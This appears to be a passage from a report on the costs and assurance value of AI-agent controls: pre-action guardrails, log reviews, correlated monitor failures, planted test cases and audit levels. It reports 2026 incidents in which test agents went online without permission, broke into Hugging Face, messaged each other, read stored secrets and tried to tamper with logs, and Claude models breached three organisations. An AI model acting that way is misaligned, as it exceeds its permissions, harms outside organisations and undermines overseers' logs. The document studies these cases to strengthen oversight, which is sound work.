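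A service that does more than match rules takes longer. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a firewall that inspects tool calls before they run, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, including the round trip to the checking service. For 99% of calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a delay of 12.4 milliseconds for a system that checks an agent's proposed action against a company's policy and the actual state of the company's computers.

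*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that Open Agent Passport takes a median of 53 milliseconds to check a call against a signed list of what the agent may do. Uchibeke founded the company that develops Open Agent Passport. The figure covers only the time on the company's servers, so a customer's agent waits longer. Evaluating the policy takes about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and looking up the agent's credentials and signing the decision take most of the rest. Running the check on the customer's computer avoids the network but took 174 milliseconds because of how the software starts a separate program.

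The slowest automated check here is a panel of AI models that vote on each action. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) report that their panel added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on how risky the action was.

The table shows each figure multiplied by the example's 1,000,000 actions a month, using the median as the average. The last row uses the decision times from Hossain and colleagues' approval study.

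| Check before the action | Delay per call | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP*, rules only | 0.011 ms | 11 seconds |
| *AgentWall* | 0.2 ms | 3 minutes |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms | 2.3 hours |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 12.4 ms | 3.4 hours |
| Open Agent Passport, online | 53 ms plus the network trip | More than 15 hours |
| Open Agent Passport, local | 174 ms | 48 hours |
| *Governed MCP*, language model | 358 ms | 99 hours |
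| *Semantic Quorum Assurance* | 1.45–4.12 s | 400–1,140 hours |
| A person | 16–39 s | 4,400–10,800 hours |

Nian and colleagues report that the agent's own model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so most of these delays matter little. Running the checks on a small model is also fairly cheap. If the language model in *Governed MCP* needed one machine for 99 hours to run a month's checks, they would cost about €300 at an assumed €3 an hour. A large commercial model would cost more.

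False alarms are likely to cost much more than delay. Aegis wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would block about 12,000 harmless actions a month in the example, costing €24,000 at €2 each. A buyer should ask about the false-alarm rate before the delay in milliseconds, which vendors like to advertise.

Outages can also disrupt work. Open Agent Passport refuses every call if the checking service is unavailable. This is the safe choice, but in the example a one-hour outage would block about 1,400 actions, a third as many as the classifier wrongly blocks in a month. Letting calls through unchecked would avoid this disruption, but it would give attackers a reason to cause outages.

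A slow check can still be worth having for a few serious actions. If the company used He and Yu's panel only for the 500 actions a month that add a vendor or place a large order, it would add at most about 35 minutes of total delay a month.

### Reviewers' time

In the worked example, most of the cost of both controls is people's time, which accounts for €8,000 of the guardrail's €10,000 and €3,000 of the monitor's €5,000. Automating more of the checking reduces that cost only to the extent that people can trust the results without reviewing them.

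*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compares an automated compliance audit with a manual one. The audit software tests an AI system against 43 criteria based on the EU's AI Act, such as whether anyone reassesses a chatbot after its source documents change. A team of lawyers and engineers first spent 72 hours auditing a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field, and found eight problems. With the software, the audit took 18 hours and found the same eight.

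People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged. Collecting the evidence took about four hours, so faster software could save no more than that. Review would take longer if the software raised more flags.

The 75% saving is a weak basis for predicting what another company would save, because Paul and Nandy developed the software themselves and give labour figures for only one system. The audit checked legal compliance and did not search a month's log for harmful actions. The software's findings matched those of the manual audit, but both may have missed problems.

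One of the eight findings is also debatable. The chatbot's owners reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. If detecting the fall means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of doing so, and a sample of 59 would reach 95%.

### How long discovery took in two 2026 cases

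*T* is the hardest quantity in the equation to estimate, but actual dates are available for two sets of incidents from 2026. In both, a developer was testing the agents' hacking skills, and the agents were not working for customers.

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Breaches disclosed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 8–13 July | From April |
| Who or what found it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI after an alert about other activity | Anthropic, by searching old test records |
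| When the developer knew | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| When the public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July |

OpenAI switched off some safeguards in its tests to measure what the models could do. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.

OpenAI learned of its own role partly by luck. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the break-in, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

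Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. *T* kept increasing because OpenAI had detected the problem but hadn't fixed it.

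OpenAI's timeline also shows how quickly harm can accumulate. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. About eleven and a half hours later they were running commands on its servers, and less than two days after first obtaining the data they were downloading its private source code. A control that stopped them within an hour of first obtaining the data would have prevented most of this, but one that took three days would have prevented none of it.

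Staff began shutting down the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and in that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's new rule about pausing activities after severe alerts will shorten *T* but raise *w*, because some false alarms will now interrupt work.

After the break-in, logs showed how far the agents had got. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company combined its own platform logs with records left on a system the agents had used, and used an AI model to decipher most of the code they had disguised. OpenAI established that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code collections.

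The logs also allowed outsiders to check OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so most of the missed warnings lay outside their investigation. In a summary of the findings under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents had tried to tamper with logs to cheat on the test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it found altered the records its graders and monitors use. If an attempt had succeeded, the reconstruction might have been wrong.

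OpenAI's disclosure of its own breaches led Anthropic to search the records of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in that search, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the search began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, and that Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Evidence of the earliest incident had therefore been in the records for about three months before a search found it in about a day.

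According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were affected. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them, so finding them took a search of the whole log. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. They might never have found out without the log review.

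Two cases can't establish a typical value for *T*, and agents trying to hack computers are unlike an agent that orders chairs. The cases may also make discovery look faster than it is, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. But they suggest that a company that keeps a log shouldn't assume it will find harm the same day, since two leading AI developers took between 12 days and about three months.

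### Whether review after the event comes too late

Developers of preventive controls often argue that log review comes too late. He and Yu, who developed one such control, a panel of models, give the example of an agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a folder of backups called "active", misunderstands the name and deletes the database's only current restore points. The agent has permission to do this, and the log would record it accurately. But He and Yu write that the data is gone by the time an operator sees the alert.

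Their example is less clear-cut than it seems, because the database is still intact and losing the backups becomes a disaster only if the disk fails before someone makes new ones. An operator who sees the alert within an hour can make a new backup and avoid most of the expected harm, while one who sees it three months later has been running a serious risk the whole time. In the equation, *D* is fairly small and *g* is large, which is when quick detection is most useful.

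The argument is much stronger for leaked data, because even very fast detection can be too slow. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested a monitor that checked an agent every second. It detected all four types of attack, typically half a second after the attack began, by which time between 50 and 519 bytes had left the system. Even 50 bytes can hold a password. At the fastest of these rates, almost two megabytes would have leaked by the time of a review 30 minutes later.

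Uchibeke points out that evaluation without enforcement finds problems only after the damage is done. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show how much damage there will be or whether anyone can repair it. Uchibeke still includes later review as one of four layers that a company should have, because it can find problems that recur across many runs.

However, there is a case for letting agents make mistakes that people can undo. Claude Code's auto mode applies this principle to edits inside the project folder, and Paul and Nandy apply it more widely. In their scheme, irreversible actions wait for a person's approval, moderately risky reversible ones run immediately and go into a queue for review within a time limit, and people review only a sample of the rest.

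This approach depends on classifying actions correctly, and some file edits have effects that nobody can undo. Even when most errors are recoverable, one that isn't can cost more than all the others combined. At the prices in the worked example, a single leak that goes unnoticed for 20 days costs €15,000, while 99 bad edits that go unnoticed for as long cost about €10,900 in total.

Defenders of logs also argue that logs are useful even when harm is irreversible, because someone still has to find out what happened, whom to warn and which passwords to change. Nian and colleagues argue that if someone complains that an agent's e-mail disclosed private information, only a good record can show whether the agent broke a rule and who was responsible. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most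 serious ones.

The alternatives to a log are poor. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text that agents write, so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote which part. In the main tests, with groups of four to six agents, it attributed more than 80% of the text correctly. But when the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, accuracy fell to between 21% and 25%, about the same as guessing among four or five agents. Even the main tests did not measure whether the agents followed the rules.

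The Hugging Face case supports using both preventive checks and logs. OpenAI's commercial products have a preventive check in which a second model reviews risky tool calls. OpenAI later ran this check on some of the records from the incident, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is good evidence that prevention was available and that testing without it had serious consequences for OpenAI. But the check would have missed some dangerous actions, and the agents kept trying for days, so OpenAI would still have needed logs to find those actions.

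### Holding an action until the review is finished

A company can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. It can hold outgoing e-mail in a queue, move deleted files to a folder that it empties after a month, or keep a new web page private until the monitor has checked the session. If the monitor flags a problem in time, the company can cancel or undo the action before it does harm.

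In the data-leak example, holding every page until the monitor has finished and a person has checked any flags would reduce the monthly cost of using the monitor alone from €705,000 to €305,000, because the 80 leaks the monitor catches would never become public. With both controls, the monthly cost would fall from €134,000 to €66,000.

Harmless pages would have to wait too. If the agent publishes 2,000 of them a month, the €68,000 saved with both controls would justify the delay if it costs less than €34 a page. A few hours' delay costs almost nothing for most product descriptions, but it could cost far more than €34 for a warning that a payment system is down. The company might let the agent publish such warnings immediately from a template that has no field for customer data.

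## How much assurance guardrails and log audits give together

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of harmful actions in March 2026, and the running example assumes that a log review misses 20%. The simplest estimate of the share that gets past both is the product, 0.17 × 0.20 = 3.4%. This is right only if the misses are independent, meaning that the review is as likely to find an action the guardrail missed as any other harmful action. If the review finds only half of the actions the guardrail missed, 8.5% get past both, which is 2.5 times the estimate.

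### Harm and undetected harm

The table follows 100 harmful actions through different combinations of controls.

| Controls | Blocked | Ran and found later | Ran and never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review alone | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Guardrail alone | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| Both, misses independent | 83 | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| Both, review finds half of what the guardrail missed | 83 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Both, review finds none of what the guardrail missed | 83 | 0 | 17 |

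When the company adds the review to the guardrail, 17 harmful actions still run. In the independent case, the company blocks or finds 96.6% of harmful actions, but it prevents only 83%, because the review finds the other 13.6% after they have run.

To tell which of the last three rows applies, the company needs to measure the review's miss rate on the actions that got past the guardrail. Testing the review by itself doesn't give that rate. Suppose the review misses 20 of a broad set of 100 harmful actions. Those 20 could include none of the 17 that the guardrail misses, or all of them. In the 8.5% case, the review misses half of those 17 but only 14% of the 83 actions the guardrail would have blocked, so its overall miss rate is still 20%.

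With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation *r* between the misses, the share that gets past both is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With 17% and 20%, a correlation of only 0.34 raises the result from 3.4% to 8.5%.

Misses can be correlated even if the two controls have nothing in common, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half are easy to recognise and half are hard. The guardrail misses 4% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the review misses 5% and 35%. Their average miss rates are still 17% and 20%. But even if their misses are independent within each half, about 5.4% of harmful actions get past both, and nearly all of these are hard ones.

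### Two controls on the same 1,053 commands

Anthropic compared its classifier with human testers on the same dangerous commands, which provides real data on commands that both missed. Anthropic reports how many commands each stopped and how many each stopped that the other missed, and the other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
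| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the misses were independent, the testers and the classifier would have missed about 100 of the same commands (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053). They missed 110 of the same commands, and the most possible was 116, the classifier's total. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or 5%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. If the misses were independent, chance would produce a difference this large in only about one in 200 studies.

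That calculation treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases, which readers can't check because Anthropic hasn't published them. If many testers saw the same few commands, the result is less certain, because one command that looked harmless to everybody could account for much of the overlap.

Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small mainly because the testers caught very little, and partly because the other check already stopped some of what they caught.

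Both of these controls act before the command runs. No published study appears to have run a live guardrail and a later log review on the same harmful actions, so we don't have the data to tell which row of the first table is most accurate.

### Why a different method helps

The closest evidence comes from combining two kinds of after-the-fact review. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Each faulty record had one fault, such as a drug dose ten times too high or an order placed without the required laboratory check. A program with fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of six AI judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about the 96% expected if their misses were independent (1 − 0.29 × 0.13).

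The results by type of fault show why the combination did so well.

| Type of fault | Number | Caught by rules | Caught by majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |

For the first four types, and for three others not listed, at least one of the two controls caught each fault. Only misreported values got past both. The rules missed 18 of those 60 and the judges missed 39. If the misses were independent, about 12 should have escaped both, and roughly that many did.

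Adding more judges helped much less. The best single judge flagged faulty records 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals, and combining all six judges widened this gap only to about 85 points. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to the large overlap in the judges' errors.

The result probably overstates how well the rules work. Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, and used only correct records that the rules had passed, so the study couldn't measure how often the rules flag correct records. But it is good evidence that a second control of a different kind can help more than several of the same kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that a method that fails for different reasons can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails together with the rest. In the running example, a review that misses 40% of harmful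 actions independently of the guardrail leaves 6.8% undetected, compared with 8.5% for the review that misses only 20% overall but half of what the guardrail missed.

### Causes of shared failure and how to reduce them

A shared model family is the easiest cause to overlook. A company might run an agent, a guardrail classifier and a log monitor that are all versions of one developer's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

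These percentages can't replace the correlation in the formula, because a monitor usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, and two such monitors that are both wrong about the same action always agree. Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the others, which is closer to a log review. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

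Buying from two suppliers is a sensible first step, but it may not be enough. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. A company should therefore test on its own cases whether two products make different mistakes.

An agent's own model can also be too lenient when it checks the agent's work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge actions they believe they took as safer than identical actions presented neutrally. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed an attacker's planted instruction. The effect was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, so a different model in a separate session should show less of this bias.

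Two controls can also fail together because they rely on the same information. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that payment monitors failed together when they read the same forged record. He recommends giving monitors separate records and adding fixed rules, which persuasive text can't override. Anthropic's classifier already uses different information from most log monitors because it doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. Anthropic points out that the classifier can still block a harmful action when a model hides its reasoning, while a monitor that reads the reasoning may detect bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

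A gap in coverage does more damage when the guardrail and the log share it. Suppose the guardrail checks only 90 of every 100 harmful actions and misses 17% of those it checks, so about 25 run. If the log records everything and the review finds 80% of the harmful actions in it, about 5 are never found. If the log omits the same 10 actions that bypass the guardrail, about 13 are never found, and improving the review can't bring that below 10.

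A log can record actions that a guardrail never checks. In the stress test of Claude Code, 51 harmful file edits ran without reaching the classifier, but a log of every tool call would have included them. A company can look for actions that both miss by comparing the log with records from the operating system or suppliers.

Some violations don't appear in the record of any single session, however complete it is. *The Oversight Gap* gives the example of one customer's private data influencing what an agent does for another. To detect this, someone has to run the task again with the first customer's data changed and compare the results. Monitors that only predicted the second run scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Applying the same rule to an actual second run scored 90.0%. A company that suspects its purchasing agent of favouring a vendor could likewise repeat some requests with the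 vendors' names swapped.

A guardrail and a log audit may also apply the same policy text. If the policy requires approval for purchases above €5,000 and doesn't mention split orders, both will pass an €8,000 purchase split into two €4,000 orders. Koch recommends checking whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or has narrowed it into a misleading rule. If both controls use the narrowed rule, neither can reveal which parts of the objective it leaves out.

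The guardrail should probably get the precise rule, and the reviewers the objective behind it, such as "nobody should be able to commit a large sum without a second person looking". Having different people write the two sets of instructions also makes it less likely that both omit the same thing. Withholding the policy from reviewers without giving them this objective instead would be a mistake. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's own restriction from their monitoring software, it caught only 37.5% of violations, and false alarms rose to 12.5%.

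Finally, the guardrail and the log audit may depend on the same software. If the harness runs the guardrail and also writes the log, a software update that drops the vendor's number can break the approved-vendor check and remove the evidence that it broke. Nian and colleagues point out that investigators can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. Separate software that records each tool call as it reaches the tool reduces this risk.

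When people review only what a monitor has flagged, their review depends entirely on the monitor. They can remove its false alarms but can't find anything it missed, so multiplying their miss rate by the monitor's would understate how much the two miss together. Reviewers provide a separate check only when they read the sample of unflagged entries described earlier.

### What each control does for the other

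A log review can supply examples for tuning a guardrail. Anthropic, for example, tuned its classifier partly on actions that someone had flagged afterwards. A review can also lead to a new rule. If reviewers find a few split orders, the company can make the guardrail add up each vendor's orders over a week.

The company can also use the review to estimate the guardrail's miss rate, but shared failures make that estimate too low. To estimate how many harmful actions ran, the company divides the number the review finds by the share it thinks the review catches. If it assumes 80% but the review finds only half of the 17 that ran, it will divide 8.5 by 0.8 and conclude that about 11 ran, so the guardrail's miss rate will appear to be 11% instead of 17%.

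The guardrail helps the review by recording actions as they happen. Nian and colleagues consider runtime enforcement the only point at which a control can both observe live actions and create protected evidence of them. Reviewers could start with the sessions that contain a recorded block, because the agent may have tried the same thing another way a few steps later.

But a better guardrail makes the review's flags less reliable. Without a guardrail, the monitor in the running example raises about 80 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about one in 14 is correct. With the guardrail, only about one in 70 is correct. Reviewers who see a real violation that rarely may start to dismiss flags by habit, much as people do with approval prompts.

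### Planted test cases

A company could try to estimate how many harmful actions both controls missed by comparing what each caught. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one control catches *A* harmful actions and the other catches *B*, with *C* caught by both, the estimated total is *A* × *B* ÷ *C*, provided the catches are independent.

We can check this method on the data for 1,053 commands, because the true total is known. The estimated total is 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978 commands. The classifier and the testers together stopped 943, so the estimate implies that both missed about 35. They actually both missed 110. A modest amount of dependence between them made the estimate of joint misses about a third of the true number.

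Planted test cases avoid this problem because the company knows the right answers. A test of both controls could work as follows.

1. Staff write harmful test actions of the kinds that matter to the company, and a harmless version of each.
2. They insert these into realistic sessions, with the tools disconnected so that nothing actually happens.
3. They record which actions the guardrail blocks.
4. They leave the others in the log and record whether an alert reaches the right person in time.
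5. They also run the review on the blocked actions, so that they can fill in a two-by-two table like the one above.

Without the harmless versions, a control that flags everything would score well. When Ghafouri's judges could read only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and did no better than chance at telling these apart from records with a fault that left the answer unchanged.

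Measuring how the controls work together takes more test cases than measuring either alone. If a company plants 100 harmful actions, the guardrail will miss about 17. If the log review then finds 10 of those, the 95% interval for the review's success rate runs from 36% to 78%. Collecting 100 guardrail misses would take almost 600 test cases. A company can save work by keeping the actions that got past the guardrail in earlier tests and planting them in the log again, until a guardrail update makes them unrepresentative.

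Tests with one violation per session may overstate how well a reviewer detects violations. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two AI models audited records, some of which contained two planted defects. For those records, the models reported exactly one defect in 62% to 100% of tasks, depending on the setting, and both in no more than 33%. A company that corrects the reported violation and closes the case could miss the second, so it should run the review again after removing the first.

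The answer key also needs checking. In the first version of that test, one step broke two rules but the key listed only one, so some correct findings were scored as errors. The company should withhold some test cases from the staff who tune the controls, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic.

Planted cases can also show whether the review is running at all. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that monitored an AI agent system in everyday use and itself failed silently ten times during the study. The paper's first draft listed only eight of these failures, and checking it against the software's change history uncovered the other two. A monitor that has stopped working produces no alerts, but a working one also produces none in a month without violations. Planting one violation a day would distinguish the two cases.

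### Anthropic's review of flagged sessions

Anthropic reviewed logs of flagged Claude Code sessions to compare a guardrail, auto mode, with human approval in real work. A model graded the sessions for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found serious harm, rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic reports a gap at every severity level it tested. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners allowed Anthropic to analyse their data.

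Because users chose their own mode, the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Those who approved each action by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

Because the percentages count only flagged sessions, they could also differ between modes even if the amount of harm were the same. Suppose each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions. The percentages would then be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out. The bias could instead hide some of auto mode's advantage.

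The grading may favour auto mode because the grading model may share the classifier's most common mistake, which was to treat something the user had said as permission for an action it didn't cover. If so, it will label the action as requested and leave the session out of the count, so the harm that the classifier missed would be the most likely to go uncounted. People could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each came from.

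### Can a log review make up for a weak guardrail?

Auditors accept a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that matters. A random sample of 1,000 log entries is not precise enough, because in the running example it has a 1.7% chance of including any of the 17 harmful actions that ran. It is closer to the controls that the PCAOB describes as monitoring other controls, which may reveal a breakdown but aren't precise enough to address the risk by themselves. Such a control can still justify less testing of other controls.

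A machine review of the whole log could be enough for mistakes that people can undo, such as a duplicate order that the supplier will cancel within a day. The company would need evidence that the review finds what this guardrail misses and that someone acts on the alerts in time to undo the mistake.

Even an accurate review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer data, unless the company holds the action until the review is finished. In that case, the review acts as a preventive control.

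In the stress test of Claude Code, the guardrail let through 81 of every 100 harmful actions. A review that found 80% of those would leave 16 undetected, almost as many as the 17 that ran undetected under the better guardrail without any review. To leave only 3.4 undetected, the review would have to find 96%. In either case, 81 harmful actions would have run, compared with 17 under the better guardrail.

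However, a log review might do fairly well on those cases, because a monitor that reads the whole log has the tool results that the classifier lacked. Log reviews compensate best for guardrails that failed because they lacked information that the log contains.

### The audit risk model applied to an agent

The audit risk model can combine these figures into the chance that an auditor accepts a false claim. Suppose the company claims that no serious harmful action went undetected last month. The inherent risk depends on how many serious harmful actions the agent attempts. Control risk is the share of those actions that gets past both of the company's controls, the guardrail and its own log review. Detection risk is the chance that the outside auditor's checks also find nothing.

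The audit model usually treats a misstatement as one event, but an agent may attempt serious harm several times. If each attempt independently has a probability *q* of getting past both controls, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets past both is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses the 17% guardrail miss rate and an audit risk of 5%. The last column assumes the less favourable case, in which 8.5% of harmful actions get past both controls.

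| Serious attempts in the month | Chance that at least one runs | At least one never found, if 3.4% get past both | At least one never found, if 8.5% do | Detection risk the auditor can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 8.5% | 59% |
| 2 | 31% | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| 10 | 84% | 29% | 59% | 8.5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 97% | Almost 100% | 5% |

The last column follows the principle in PCAOB's *AS 1101* that the higher the risk of a misstatement, the lower detection risk has to be. The controls help the auditor a great deal with this claim when there are one or two serious attempts a month. With 100 a month, they give almost no help, even though they stop or find more than 90% of the attempts. The acceptable detection risk is then 5%, the same as for a company with no tested controls.

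Even a detection risk of 31% is hard to achieve by random sampling. An auditor who reads a random 1,000 of 996,000 log entries has about one chance in a thousand of drawing a particular harmful action, and she would have to read 69% of the log to have a 69% chance. But if every serious action has to be a new vendor or an order above €5,000, she can read all 480 such actions that ran. If she recognises 80% of the harmful ones, the detection risk is about 20%, or somewhat more if the actions that deceived both of the company's controls are also harder for her to recognise.

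## What an outside auditor can certify about a deployed AI system

An outside auditor can state only what her own evidence supports, even if the company knows a good deal about its agent from planting test cases and searching its own logs. Customers and regulators will rely on her exact words, whose meaning depends on the kind of report she signs.

### Kinds of report

Companies that handle data for others, such as payroll firms, often give their customers an auditor's report on their controls. In the United States, this is usually a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, which comes in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the tests and their results.

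A Type 1 report on the purchasing agent might establish that on 30 June the guardrail had a suitable rule against ordering from unapproved vendors. The report would still be correct even if an engineer switched the rule off on 1 July. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would need evidence that the rule ran throughout those months and that nobody changed it without permission.

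Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that leading AI developers already publish security certifications, including SOC 2, which covers security and related matters such as privacy. They found little evidence that outside assurance covers whether the developers follow their own safety frameworks. A clean SOC 2 report also doesn't show what share of harmful actions a guardrail misses.

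Reports also differ in how much work supports them. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and compares figures, then concludes that nothing came to her attention to suggest the company's claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, she tests enough to say that in her opinion the claim is right. The limited conclusion can be true just because she didn't look at much. For example, a random sample of 1,000 entries from the purchasing agent's log would probably show nothing wrong even if the agent had no guardrail.

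### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, auditors mainly test one system through an API, which lets outside software send it requests.

| Level | Access and evidence | Example conclusion | What it cannot detect |
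|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access, with safety classifiers on or off, and company statements taken largely on trust | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
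| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | The auditors can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden ones above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on modifying its models, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

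Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

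The levels describe audits of whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might rightly conclude that the purchasing agent is well controlled while the same company runs a payroll agent with wider permissions and no guardrail. OpenAI monitored its coding agents closely, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing other work.

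An auditor can test a guardrail at AAL-1. If she can submit test actions and switch the classifier on and off, she can measure its miss rate on those actions. But she has to trust the company's claim that the same guardrail, with the same settings, is checking real orders. At AAL-2, she verifies this herself.

An audit of deployment logs needs at least AAL-2, because the auditor has to see internal records and compare them with what staff do. At that level, she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. Tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure belongs to AAL-4, though logging a single agent this way takes few resources.

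Deep access is also less useful if the company chooses what the auditor examines, as OpenAI did when it limited its outside investigators to one week in July. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their scope as they learn more, because otherwise a company can technically keep a commitment while important risks go unexamined.

### Internal audit and system-level tests

An internal audit function is a team that checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board, so the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies. Gomez and colleagues propose them for AI developers and distinguish three kinds of audit.

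- A model-level audit tests the model and its safeguards, including how reliably a classifier blocks harmful outputs.
- A system-level audit tests whether the surrounding controls, such as logging, monitoring and incident response, work in live use.
- A governance-level audit tests whether the right people make the decisions, with the right information.

For the purchasing agent, a system-level auditor could plant an €8,000 order split into two, then check that both halves appear in the log, that the monitor raises an alert, and that somebody stops the payment. This evidence is realistic and stays valid longer than a model-level result, because logging and response procedures change more slowly than models and attacks.

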